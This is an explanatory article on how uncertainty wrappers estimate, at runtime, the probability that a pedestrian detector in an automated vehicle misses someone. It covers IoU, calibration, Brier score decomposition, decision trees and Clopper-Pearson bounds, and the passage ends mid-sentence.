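# Perception uncertainty in person detection and the uncertainty wrappers that estimate it at runtime

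## What uncertainty means for a person detector

A person detector takes in an image, usually from a camera, and returns the position of every person it finds. Most current detectors are deep neural networks, trained on labelled images rather than programmed with explicit rules. Automated vehicles use them to avoid pedestrians. No detector finds everyone, and the failure rate depends on the scene. A distant person in fog is harder to detect than a nearby one in daylight. Perception uncertainty is the probability that the detector's output is wrong in the given situation. An uncertainty wrapper is a separate component around the detector that estimates this probability while the system runs, and the meaning of the estimate depends on which errors are counted.

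### Boxes, scores and overlap

For each candidate person, the detector outputs a rectangle, called the bounding box, and a number between 0 and 1, called the detector score. Much of the literature calls this score the detector's confidence, but it is unrelated to the confidence level of a statistical bound. One person usually triggers many overlapping boxes, so a clean-up step called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes its close neighbours. A score threshold then removes the remaining boxes with low scores. Developers choose different thresholds. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, set it at 0.5 for the detector YOLOv3. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, started from 0.01 and then looked for a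 suitable threshold for each of 44 pedestrian detectors.

To count errors, a tester compares the detector's boxes with labels, which are boxes that people drew by hand or that a simulator recorded. The two rarely agree to the pixel. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the area that both boxes cover divided by the area that at least one of them covers:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

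IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. If a labelled box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 15 pixels too far to the right, they share 25 × 100 = 2,500 pixels and together cover 5,500, so the IoU is 0.45. The detector's box is wrong under the limit of 0.5, which *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) gives as a common choice, but right under the limit of 0.25 that Gerber and colleagues used. For a person only 4 pixels wide, a shift of 1.5 pixels has the same effect. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), a study of tiny persons in infrared drone images, drops IoU as the test of correctness for this reason.

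Datasets also lack labels for some objects. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports results on several standard datasets before and after their labels were checked. On the driving dataset KITTI, some general-purpose detectors did better after the check, presumably because some of their correct boxes had been counted as false when the labels were missing. A measured error rate therefore includes some of the labellers' errors.

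### Misses, false detections and misplaced boxes

A detector can fail to detect a person who is present (a miss), output a box where there is nobody (a false detection), or put a box on a real person in the wrong place. Suppose a test set contains 100 persons, the detector outputs 90 boxes, and 80 of them match a person with an IoU above 0.5. The detector missed 20 persons, so the probability of a miss is 20%. Ten boxes match nobody, so the probability that a given box is false is 10 in 90, or 11%. Suppose also that five of those ten boxes lie on otherwise undetected persons, with an IoU between 0.25 and 0.5. Lowering the IoU limit to 0.25 reduces the miss rate to 15% and the rate of false boxes to 5.6%. Of the 85 boxes on real persons, 5, or 5.9%, are in the wrong place.

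All these figures describe the same detector on the same images. At the stricter limit, each of the five misplaced boxes counts as both a miss and a false detection. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) also notes this double counting for large position errors. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) accordingly defines uncertainty as the probability of one specific failure mode, and adds that nobody can interpret an estimate without knowing which mode it refers to.

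Misses matter most for safety because they can end in a collision, while a false detection may cause needless braking. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) write in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* that a miss "leaves no trace at run time", since there is no box for a later component to inspect. An estimate of the miss probability therefore has to describe a situation, such as a person 20 metres ahead in the current fog, rather than a box.

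Misses also differ in how much they matter. Feifel and colleagues singled out clearly visible pedestrians close enough for emergency braking to matter. For a car at 30 km/h, they calculated a distance of 22 metres, at which a person 1.7 metres tall fills about 190 pixels of image height in their dataset. Only 348 of the 1,617 clearly visible pedestrians in the validation data stood that close. The usual benchmark figure mostly reflected the distant ones, and it ranked the detectors differently from the miss rate for near pedestrians. Even at the score threshold of 0.01, seven of the 44 detectors each missed one of the 348 near pedestrians (0.29%). Feifel and colleagues also distinguished between types of false detection. Boxes with the right centre but the wrong size, or boxes close to a real person, disturb a vehicle less than "ghost" detections in empty parts of the scene.

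Taylor and colleagues, in a preprint whose main method is still partly a plan, turn the unequal costs into a rule for which boxes to keep. Let λ be the number of false alarms that a user accepts to avoid one miss, and p the probability that a box contains a real object. Keeping the box costs 1 − p false alarms on average, and dropping it costs λp. Keeping it is the cheaper choice when

$$p \ge \frac{1}{1+\lambda}.$$

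With λ = 10, a box should stay even if it has only a 9.1% chance of being real. Keeping such low-probability boxes can't recover objects that have no box. In the road scenes Taylor and colleagues used, 11–18% of objects (vehicles and two-wheelers as well as persons) had no matching box, even at a score threshold of 0.001. The rule also works only if p is a true probability.

### Why a detector score is not a probability of being right

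A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency of correct outputs. For example, out of 100 boxes with a score of 0.3, about 30 should be correct (*Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors*, 2021). Ordinary training does not ensure this. *Confidence Calibration for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2022) reports that modern detectors tend to be miscalibrated, and *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) found that the gap between score and frequency depends strongly on the box's position and grows towards the edges of the image. A pedestrian about to step into the road from the side would often appear there.

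Developers can correct part of this afterwards by fitting a function that maps raw scores to observed frequencies on fresh labelled data. The corrected score estimates how likely an existing box is to be correct, but a person without a box has no score to correct. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) notes that, more generally, object detectors output no probability that a region is free, so there is nothing to rescale. Its experiments used the scores as a stand-in for that probability. A simple correction reduced the average calibration error from 0.99 to 0.002 for test regions of one fixed size, but at other region sizes the error returned to about its uncorrected level.

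Misses also arise at different points inside the network. In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) identified five mechanisms, each a failure of a particular component, and found that the share of misses each one causes differs considerably between standard benchmarks and images from deployed robots. A correction fitted on benchmark images may therefore not address the failures that are most common in the field.

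### What an average error rate hides

If the detector's score is not a suitable measure of uncertainty, the obvious alternative is its error rate in a test. For example, a developer might test a detector on 1,000 persons in two kinds of weather.

| Weather | Persons present | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 900 | 18 | 2% |
| Fog | 100 | 32 | 32% |
| Both | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

A vehicle that always uses the 5% figure overstates the danger on clear days by a factor of 2.5 and understates it in fog by a factor of more than six. The figure also depends on the mix of weather in the test. If the test had equal numbers of people in fog and in clear weather, the figure would be 17% for the same detector.

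The same happens with real data. Taylor and colleagues set a score threshold on clear daytime images so that the detector would miss at most 20% of objects. At night, the detector missed 28–36% with the same threshold. Getting back to 20% required a separate night-time threshold, which produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

An estimator that assigns 5% uncertainty to every person in the table is perfectly calibrated over the whole test, but it doesn't help in fog because its estimate stays the same. In the Lamarr Institute's *Uncertainty estimation* (2022), Maram Akila and Joachim Sicking therefore ask for estimates that are calibrated and depend on the current input. Czarnecki and Salay (2018) make a similar demand from safety engineering in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*. They argue that a vehicle's risk analysis should set limits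 on perception uncertainty for different driving situations, because the crash risk of a wrong output differs between them.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

The detector also missed 18 persons in clear weather, so fog does not explain every error in the table. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (Kläs, 2018) describes a classification that Kläs had proposed with A. M. Vollmer and that later work calls the onion shell model. Each of its three layers calls for a different activity from the developer.

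The core is model fit, the error that remains when the input is good and the model is used in its intended setting. It comes from limited training data, a model that is too simple or too flexible, and randomness that no model could remove. Ordinary testing on clean images measures this error, which is the 2% in the example.

The layer around model fit is input quality, called data quality in the earliest texts. It covers the additional error caused by conditions such as fog, darkness and dirt on the lens. Kläs assigns to this layer the difference between the error that model fit explains and the error that a tester observes. In the example, this difference is 30 percentage points for fog. Estimating the additional error at runtime requires measurements of the conditions and tests that cover them.

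The outer layer, scope compliance, concerns use outside the target application scope. Gerber and colleagues, for instance, defined their scope as a vehicle in a German urban environment with pedestrians up to 25 metres away. A person at 60 metres on a country road is outside that scope, so tests within it support no statistical claim about that person. The environment can also change until the test data no longer represents it, even if the vehicle stays in the same area. Kläs mentions that more than 40 German traffic signs were new, changed or obsolete in 2017 alone.

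Machine-learning texts more often divide uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the data. For example, if a parked van hides most of a pedestrian, the image may not contain enough information for anyone to tell whether a person is there. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, typically because its training data did not cover the case. Akila and Sicking's example is a pedestrian in a lion costume at carnival time.

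The two divisions do not correspond one to one. Scope problems are mostly epistemic. Fog is largely aleatoric, but a detector may also do badly in fog because its training set held few foggy images, and more of them would fix that part. Model fit contains both kinds of uncertainty. The onion shell is practical because a developer can assign errors to its layers by testing and monitoring, without first deciding whether more data would have prevented them. It is coarser than some alternatives. Czarnecki and Salay list seven sources, including disagreement between labellers and vagueness about who counts as a pedestrian, and neither of these has its own layer in the onion shell.

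Kläs also gives a reason to estimate uncertainty outside the detector. Knowing that an image has low resolution does not help a model recognise what is in it, so training tends to discard that information, even though it is valuable for judging how far to trust the result.

### Measuring the quality of the estimates

A single estimate cannot be checked. If the stated probability of a miss was 0.3 and the detector found the person, the 0.3 was neither right nor wrong. As Kläs points out, evaluation is possible only over sets of cases. The standard measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability of error *u* and what happened, *e*, which is 1 for an error and 0 for none:

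$$\mathrm{bs}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(u_i-e_i)^2$$

Lower is better. An estimator achieves the lowest expected score only by stating the true probability, so exaggeration in either direction does not pay.

The score mixes different virtues, and A. H. Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate them. Put all cases with the same stated value into one group. Group *k* contains a share *w*<sub>k</sub> of the cases, has the stated value *u*<sub>k</sub> and an observed error rate *r*<sub>k</sub>. The average squared difference within it is

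$$r_k(u_k-1)^2+(1-r_k)u_k^2=(u_k-r_k)^2+r_k(1-r_k).$$

Summing over the groups, with *r* for the overall error rate, gives the result that *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives step by step:

$$\mathrm{bs}=\underbrace{r(1-r)}_{\text{variance}}-\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(r_k-r)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(u_k-r_k)^2}_{\text{unreliability}}$$

Variance depends only on how often the detector errs, so no estimator can change it. Many texts call this term "uncertainty", which can be confusing. Variance equals the Brier score of an estimator that always outputs the average error rate, and *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) uses it as the benchmark a useful estimator must beat. Resolution measures how well the groups separate dangerous situations from harmless ones. Unreliability measures the calibration error within the groups.

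Gerber and colleagues derive two more terms. Unspecificity is variance minus resolution, which is the part of the variation in errors that the groups don't explain. Overconfidence is the part of unreliability that comes from groups where the stated probability of error was lower than the observed error rate.

Ten cases illustrate the terms. The detector misses one of five persons in clear weather and three of five in fog. The error rates are 0.2 and 0.6, the overall rate is 0.4, and the variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Any estimator that gives clear weather and fog different values has a resolution of 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.04. The table compares four estimators.

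| Estimator | Stated in clear / fog | Brier score | Resolution | Unspecificity | Unreliability | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average only | 0.4 / 0.4 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact | 0.2 / 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Cautious | 0.3 / 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Optimistic | 0.1 / 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The value in the cautious row is an average over ten persons. In clear weather, the four detected persons contribute 0.3² = 0.09 each and the missed one contributes 0.7² = 0.49, for a total of 0.85. In fog, the three missed persons contribute 0.3² = 0.09 each and the two detected ones contribute 0.7² = 0.49 each, for a total of 1.25. The two totals add up to 2.10, and dividing by ten gives 0.21.

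The cautious and the optimistic estimator have the same Brier score, but only the optimistic one would lead a vehicle to drive too fast for the conditions. A dependable uncertainty estimate is an upper bound that holds at a stated confidence level. It is designed to err on the side of caution, even though this adds a little unreliability.

A weakness of this split is that it depends on how the cases are grouped. If every case has a different stated value, each group contains one case, and its observed error rate is either 0 or 1. Unspecificity then falls to zero and the entire Brier score appears as unreliability, even if the estimates are sensible. Gerber and colleagues compared a decision tree, which outputs a limited set of values, with a random forest, which averages many trees and outputs far more. Their Brier scores were close, at 0.122 for the tree and 0.119 for the forest, but the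 tree's unreliability was 0.0007 and the forest's was 0.113. Gerber and colleagues judged the forest less attractive for that reason. However, the forest's unspecificity was only 0.006, which would mean that its groups separated hits from misses almost perfectly. Very small groups would produce the same pattern, so part of the forest's apparent overconfidence probably comes from the grouping.

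## How an uncertainty wrapper is built

An uncertainty wrapper groups situations in which the detector errs about equally often and gives each group its own upper bound on its error rate. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) sets out the design and its mathematics, with traffic sign recognition as the example. Kläs and Jöckel (2020) added a framework for building and validating wrappers. *Model-Based Engineering of Collaborative Embedded Systems* (Böhm, Broy and colleagues, 2021) describes each part of the architecture.

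### The parts of a wrapper

The wrapper treats the detector as a black box. It uses the detector's inputs and outputs but not its internal values, so developers can add a wrapper to an existing detector without retraining it. The wrapper receives the camera image, a requested confidence level, and signals that the detector does not use, such as GPS position and rain sensor readings. It passes on the detector's output unchanged, along with an upper bound on the probability that this output is wrong. Four models and a combination rule produce the bound.

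| Part | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quality model | Raw signals, such as the rain sensor's | Quality factors, such as rainfall in mm/h |
| Quality impact model | Quality factors | Uncertainty inside the target application scope |
| Scope model | Raw signals, such as the GPS position | Scope factors, such as whether the vehicle is in Germany |
| Scope compliance model | Scope factors | Probability that the vehicle is outside the scope |
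| Combination rule | The uncertainty and the probability | Dependable uncertainty estimate |

The design separates measuring a condition from estimating its effect. Gerber and colleagues mention a rain sensor and a neural network that recognises rain in the image as two ways to obtain the same quality factor. A developer could swap one for the other without changing the structure of the quality impact model, but the error rates would need recalibrating because the two have different measurement errors.

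Kläs and Jöckel's poster *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components* shows how the parts interact in a component that recognises German traffic signs. In three cases, the component reports a speed limit of 50 and the requested confidence level is 99.99%; only the additional signals, weather and location, differ. In dry weather in Germany, the wrapper gives an uncertainty below 0.2%. With 7 mm of rain per hour at the same place, the uncertainty is below 1.7%. In New York, also in dry weather, it is "below 100%", which means that the wrapper offers no assurance.

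### Choosing the scope and the factors

Developers first define the target application scope, which determines which data count as representative. The definition must be precise enough for developers to draw calibration data from the scope and for the vehicle to check at runtime whether it is still inside, so a phrase such as "city traffic" is too vague. The scope that Gerber and colleagues chose allows both, since a map can delimit German cities and weather records show which conditions occur there and how often.

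The developers then list the conditions within this scope that could make the detector fail. For traffic signs, Groß and colleagues used nine: rain, darkness, haze, natural backlight, artificial backlight, dirt on the sign, dirt on the lens, a steamed-up lens and motion blur. For pedestrians, Gerber and colleagues recorded the distance, the degree of occlusion, the type of pedestrian and measures of the image region the pedestrian occupies. They also recorded the position of the sun, clouds, rain, fog, wind and the wetness of the road.

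A factor is useful only if the vehicle can measure or calculate it. Many cars already have a rain sensor, and software can calculate the sun's angle from the time and the car's position. Distance is harder to obtain. Gerber and colleagues took it from a simulator, which records every pedestrian's position, but on a real road a camera-based detector gives no distance for a person it has missed. The wrapper must then get the distance from another sensor, such as radar, or calculate the bound for an assumed person, for example one standing 8 metres ahead. Occlusion and pedestrian type pose the same problem.

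Factors can also describe the model's output. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) presents wrappers for four small neural networks that classify blood cells. One factor was the network's own answer, because a network may err more often when it classifies a cell as a certain type than when it classifies it as not that type. Another was the share of similar cells in the same sample that had received the same answer. Neither factor requires access to the network's internals. Each network had its own wrapper, since the networks differed in performance and in the factors that influenced it.

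### Growing the tree

The next step is to run the detector on labelled images and mark each output as right or wrong. In a dataset for misses, each row stands for one person in one image and records the quality factor values and whether the detector found that person. Gerber and colleagues left out pedestrians who were less than half visible within the image, so their bounds do not cover somebody just entering the picture. A wrapper for false detections would need one row per detected box instead.

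Developers need separate datasets for training the tree, calibrating it and evaluating the finished wrapper. Gerber and colleagues varied the weather uniformly in the training data so that the tree could learn from rare conditions too. For calibration and evaluation, they drew the simulated weather from ten years of observations, because those datasets have to reflect how often a vehicle would meet each condition. They also kept all images from each recorded sequence in the same dataset, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

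The quality impact model is usually a decision tree. It consists of nodes that each compare one factor with a threshold, and of leaves, the groups in which the paths end. Groß and colleagues grew theirs with CART, a standard algorithm that tries the available factors and thresholds at each node and keeps the split that separates errors from correct outputs best. CART can measure this with the Gini impurity, which for a group with the error rate *r* is

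$$G=2r(1-r).$$

The impurity is zero if all outputs in the group are right or all are wrong, and it is largest if half of them are wrong. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 persons and the detector missed 200 of them, so that G = 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The algorithm compares two possible splits:

| Split | First group | Second group | Average impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, at 12 m | Near: 30 of 600 missed | Far: 170 of 400 missed | 0.253 |
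| Rainfall, at 2 mm/h | Dry: 105 of 700 missed | Rain: 95 of 300 missed | 0.308 |

Splitting on distance lowers the impurity more, so distance becomes the first node. The algorithm then repeats the search within each of the two groups. The Gini impurity is twice the variance term of the Brier score, so the split that lowers it most also adds most to the resolution on the training data.

Without a limit, the algorithm would keep splitting until each leaf held only a few cases. Groß and colleagues stopped at a depth of eight comparisons, then pruned the tree by merging small leaves with their neighbours until every leaf contained at least 200 calibration cases. Jöckel and colleagues set the minimum at 200 cases for one cell type and at 50 for the other three.

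In an invented example, a small tree for a daytime pedestrian detector first checks whether the person is less than 12 metres away. If so, it checks whether the rainfall is below 2 mm/h, and if that is also true, whether the sun is at least 10 degrees above the horizon. For people further away, it checks only the rainfall. When the camera captures a person 8 metres ahead while the rain sensor reads 0 mm/h and the sun is 35 degrees above the horizon, the case ends in the leaf "near, dry, high sun".

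### From error rates to upper bounds

The training data determine the shape of the tree, but the error rates they give in its leaves are unsuitable as estimates. CART chose thresholds that separated the errors in these particular data, and some of that separation is due to chance. The training data also vary the weather uniformly, so they contain more fog and heavy rain than a vehicle normally meets. The developers therefore run the calibration data through the finished tree and recount the cases and misses in each leaf.

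The recomputed rate is an estimate, so the wrapper replaces it with an upper confidence bound. If a leaf contains 1,000 calibration cases without a miss, for example, the observed rate is zero, but this doesn't show that the detector never fails in this situation. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) uses the upper limit of a binomial confidence interval for the failure rate in a test. This interval has several variants. The Clopper-Pearson bound is the cautious standard choice because it uses the exact binomial distribution instead of an approximation.

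Suppose the detector made *k* errors in *n* calibration cases, and CL is the requested confidence level. The one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound *u*<sub>q</sub> is the error probability at which *k* or fewer errors would occur with a probability of only 1 − CL:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,u_q^{\,i}\,(1-u_q)^{n-i}=1-\mathrm{CL}$$

If there were no errors, only the term for *i* = 0 remains, and the equation can be solved directly:

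$$(1-u_q)^n=1-\mathrm{CL}\quad\Rightarrow\quad u_q=1-(1-\mathrm{CL})^{1/n}$$

For the leaf in the example, *n* is 1,000 and CL is 0.9999, so the bound is 1 − 0.0001<sup>1/1000</sup> = 0.0092, or 0.92%. If the true miss probability were 0.92% or higher, a run of 1,000 cases without a miss would happen at most once in 10,000 attempts. A single miss would raise the bound to about 1.2%. This reasoning assumes that the calibration cases are independent and representative of the situations in which the vehicle uses the leaf.

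A numerical example from Kläs and colleagues is consistent with the Clopper-Pearson bound. To show at 99.99% confidence that a component overlooks at most 0.2% of stop signs, they require fewer than 149 misses in 100,000 test images, which is an observed rate below 0.15%. Solving the equation above gives about the same limit.

In leaves without any errors, the bound depends only on the number of cases and the confidence level.

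| Error-free cases in the leaf | Bound at 99% | Bound at 99.9% | Bound at 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.8% | 13% | 17% |
| 200 | 2.3% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.46% | 0.69% | 0.92% |
| 10,000 | 0.046% | 0.069% | 0.092% |

Raising the confidence level from 99% to 99.99% makes the permitted chance that the bound is wrong a hundred times smaller, but only about doubles the bound. Halving the bound takes about twice as many cases. The value of 0.2% on the poster by Kläs and Jöckel would take about 4,600 error-free cases. As the table also shows, the minimum leaf size limits how low the bound can be. Groß and colleagues requested 99.9% confidence, so a leaf with their minimum of 200 cases could not have a bound below 3.4%, even if the model had made no errors. At the 99% that Jöckel and colleagues requested, a leaf with 50 cases could not have a bound below 8.8%.

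The complete example tree might look like this after calibration:

| Leaf | Calibration cases | Misses | Observed miss rate | Bound at 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near, dry, high sun | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.92% |
| Near, dry, low sun | 200 | 10 | 5% | 13% |
| Near, rain | 500 | 10 | 2% | 5.5% |
| Far, dry | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 14% |
| Far, rain | 300 | 90 | 30% | 41% |

If it starts to rain heavily, the person 8 metres ahead moves from the first leaf to the third, and the bound increases from 0.92% to 5.5%. The leaf for low sun has nearly the same bound as the leaf for distant persons in dry weather, although the detector misses people only half as often in low sun. The low-sun leaf has only 200 calibration cases, so much of its 13% bound is due to a lack of data and not the difficulty of the scene. More images with low sun would bring the bound closer to 5%.

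Kläs and Jöckel relate these steps to the terms of the Brier score. Grouping raises the resolution, calibration makes the estimates more reliable, and the confidence bound makes overconfidence less likely. They add that scope checks lower the variance.

### Adding the scope term

The bound of 0.92% applies only inside the target application scope, so the scope compliance model has to provide the probability that the vehicle has left that scope. According to Groß and colleagues, the model can do this by checking fixed boundaries, such as a region on the map, or by calculating how similar the current data are to the data used in development.

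Boundary checks are simple but find only departures from the scope that somebody foresaw. A GPS check, for example, would not detect a redesigned traffic sign. Similarity measures can react to such changes, but they usually need more than one image. *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (2023) describes SafeML, a method that collects inputs at runtime until there are enough to compare their statistical distribution with that of the training data. If the distance between the distributions clearly exceeds a threshold, the system can, for example, call a human operator. The original SafeML procedure included no guidance on how many inputs to collect or where to set the threshold, and a later framework addressed both. Even with good settings, SafeML cannot show that one particular image lies outside the scope, because it evaluates a series of inputs together.

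Once the probability of being outside the scope, *p*<sub>out</sub>, is known, the combination follows from elementary probability. An output can be wrong inside the scope or outside it:

$$P(\text{error})=P(\text{error}\mid\text{inside})\,(1-p_{\text{out}})+P(\text{error}\mid\text{outside})\,p_{\text{out}}$$

The leaf supplies a bound for the error probability inside the scope. No test can supply one for the outside, because there are infinitely many possible inputs and no representative sample of them. Kläs and Sembach therefore assume the worst case, in which outputs outside the scope are never correct. Kläs and colleagues make the same assumption in their later safety argument. With an error probability of 1 outside the scope, the formula becomes

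$$u=u_q\,(1-p_{\text{out}})+p_{\text{out}}.$$

If the vehicle in the example is close to the edge of its permitted region, the scope compliance model might estimate a 1% probability that it is outside. The combined bound is then 0.0092 × 0.99 + 0.01 = 0.0191, or 1.9%. The bound stays at 0.92% if the vehicle is certainly inside and rises to 100% if it is certainly outside, as in the New York case.

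The worst-case assumption is pessimistic, since a pedestrian detector does not stop working when it is used in another country. The assumption also prevents the combined bound from ever being lower than the scope term. If the scope term is 1%, the bound stays at 1% or more no matter how many calibration images are added.

The scope term also has a weaker basis than the leaf bound. Kläs and colleagues state that developers usually cannot derive the probability of out-of-scope use from statistics alone and need expert estimates, which should be pessimistic enough for the stated confidence level. In their stop sign example, they imagine an estimate based on the past positions of a vehicle fleet and on how often signs have changed. The estimate grows over time because the road environment becomes less like the test data. When it reaches 0.05%, the component needs a bound of about 0.15% in testing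 to meet the overall target of 0.2%. The 99.99% confidence level for the combined value therefore holds only if the experts' estimates are pessimistic enough.

Practical experience with the scope compliance model is also limited. Groß et al. and Jöckel et al. both left it out because all their data came from inside the scope, so their results provide little evidence of how well a wrapper can detect that it has left its scope.

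### Why a readable tree and a separate component

A decision tree divides all situations into a fixed number of groups, so a developer can count the cases and errors in each one, which the binomial bound requires. More flexible models could also map factors to error probabilities, but a model that gives nearly every situation its own value has no such groups to count in.

People can also read the tree, because each estimate comes from one path of conditions, such as "nearer than 12 metres, less than 2 mm of rain per hour, sun above 10 degrees". A specialist in driver assistance who has never worked with neural networks can judge whether these thresholds are plausible. A tree that assigned a lower miss rate to dense fog than to clear weather would suggest a mistake in the data. The calculation is also fast, since a tree of depth eight needs at most eight comparisons per estimate.

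Böhm and colleagues give several reasons for keeping the wrapper outside the detector. The estimates do not rely on the detector's training data, on which a model usually performs better than on new images. The wrapper also covers scope compliance, which other approaches often neglect. Safety assessors can examine the wrapper without understanding the network. However, the wrapper still depends on the detector, because the error rates in its leaves were measured on one version. After an update, the developers have to run the new version on the calibration data and count the errors again.

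Collecting the data takes the most effort. Every calibration case needs a correct label for the detector's output and a value for every factor, and ordinary image collections rarely record rainfall or dirt on the lens. Gerber and colleagues avoided the problem by using a simulator, which gave them about 1.2 million training cases and 400,000 calibration cases. Groß and colleagues added artificial rain, haze and dirt to real photographs of traffic signs. They created 2.7 million realistic combinations of conditions from weather records and street locations, then drew 28 for each series of photographs in the calibration and test data. In both studies, the error rates apply to real roads only if the artificial conditions affect the model in the same way as real ones.

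The vehicle needs the corresponding sensors during operation, and their errors affect the result. In the example tree, if a rain gauge reads 1.9 mm/h instead of 2.1 mm/h, the nearby person falls into a leaf with a different bound. Gerber and colleagues show such a jump in a tree for pedestrians, which gave an uncertainty of 16% at a distance of 11.450 metres and 43% at 11.451 metres. Both values are statistically correct as averages for their groups, but a pedestrian does not become that much harder to detect within a millimetre. There are smoother alternatives to the single tree, but they are somewhat harder to read.

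Coarse groups also hide differences within a leaf. If the developers of the example tree had no measurement of the sun's angle, the two leaves for near persons in dry weather would form one leaf with 10 misses in 1,200 cases and a bound of 2.3%. This bound is valid for the mixture, but it is two and a half times the separate bound of 0.92% for a high sun and less than half the 5% miss rate in the calibration data for a low sun.

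More factors and deeper trees reduce this problem but spread the calibration data over more leaves. A tree with eight levels of comparisons can have up to 256 leaves. To state an uncertainty of 0.92% in each of the 256 leaves at 99.99% confidence, the developers would need 1,000 error-free cases per leaf, or 256,000 in total. Real driving data are not evenly distributed, and the dangerous combinations, such as a partly hidden person in fog at dusk, are among the rarest.

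## What the statistical bound guarantees

In the example tree, the leaf for near persons in dry weather with a high sun has a bound of 0.92% at 99.99% confidence. The two percentages refer to different things. The 0.92% is an error rate for a group: of all the persons the vehicle meets in situations belonging to this leaf, the detector misses at most 0.92% in the long run. The 99.99% concerns the calibration. If 10,000 teams each collected their own 1,000 calibration cases and calculated a bound from them, on average no more than one team would get a bound below the true miss rate. With *r* for the true miss rate in the leaf and *U* for the bound, which varies with the calibration data,

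$$P_{\text{calibration}}(r\le U)\ge \mathrm{CL}.$$

No team can tell from its own data whether it is the unlucky one.

Neither percentage describes the image the camera has just taken. As Kläs and colleagues point out, software in the same state always gives the same output for the same input, so the detector either finds the person in a particular image every time or misses them every time. The 0.92% reflects only that nobody knows which image from the leaf will come next. An image of a person in a dark coat against a dark hedge may belong to the same leaf as an image of a person in a yellow jacket, and the wrapper gives both the same bound even if the detector always misses the person in the dark coat.

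In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) distinguish bounds on the error for the current input from bounds on the average error over all possible next inputs. A leaf bound lies between the two. They consider the average sufficient if perception failures are unrelated to failures elsewhere in the system. But if fog impairs the camera and another sensor together, the vehicle needs an estimate for the current input. They concede that any such statistical guarantee is weaker than a proof that no failure can occur, but regard that proof as infeasible in an open environment.

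Bensalem and colleagues propose a monitor that resembles an uncertainty wrapper. It groups recorded cases by similarity and gives each group its own error bound and confidence. However, the groups can come from the network's internal features instead of readable conditions such as rain. The monitor also needs an estimate of how often future inputs will fall into any known group, and they left combining this estimate with the group bounds for later work.

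### Conditions for a valid bound

Kläs and colleagues require correctly labeled calibration data that the developers have not used before and that represent the target application scope. The binomial formula also requires independent cases, and the detector must not change after calibration.

Representativeness matters most inside each leaf. Suppose the detector misses 4% of half-hidden persons and almost none of the others, and the tree has no factor for occlusion. If 2% of the persons in a leaf's calibration data are half hidden, the miss rate is 0.08%, and 1,000 cases without a miss would not be unusual. On a street lined with parked cars, where 30% are half hidden, the miss rate is 1.2%, so the bound of 0.92% is too low even though it was calculated correctly.

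A change in how often each leaf occurs matters less. If it rains twice as often as in the calibration data, the vehicle uses the rain leaves more often, but their miss rates stay the same as long as the rain within each leaf is no heavier. The tree therefore protects only against shifts in the factors it contains.

Dependence between cases makes the data look more plentiful than they are. A thousand calibration cases might consist of 50 video frames of each of 20 pedestrians. If all frames of a pedestrian give the same result, there are only 20 independent cases, and the bound is 37% instead of 0.92%. Real data lie between these extremes. Jöckel and colleagues calibrated their blood-cell wrappers on 2,294,156 cases, but these came from only 33 blood samples.

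The tree must be final before calibration because searching the calibration data for good groups tends to select those that have few errors by luck. Suppose the detector misses 5% of persons in every situation, and a developer looks at 100 separate groups of 100 cases. A group without a miss would get a bound of 4.5% at 99% confidence, which is below the true rate. A group chosen in advance has a 0.6% chance of this, within the permitted 1%. But the chance that at least one of the 100 groups has no miss is 45%, so a developer who picks the group with the fewest misses will often report a bound that is too low. Jöckel and colleagues also used the calibration data to prune leaves with too few cases, but this should do little harm because it depends on the number of cases and not on the number of errors.

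The detector includes everything that decides between a hit and a miss, even the score threshold. Suppose it found all 1,000 persons in the leaf at a threshold of 0.3, but 15 of them had scores below 0.5. If a developer later raises the threshold to 0.5 to reduce false alarms, these 15 become misses, and the observed miss rate of 1.5% exceeds the old bound. A different lens or stronger image compression could have a similar effect.

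Wrong labels can hide errors. Kläs and colleagues make the pessimistic assumption that every labelling error hides a failure, and they add the labelling error rate to the bound from the test:

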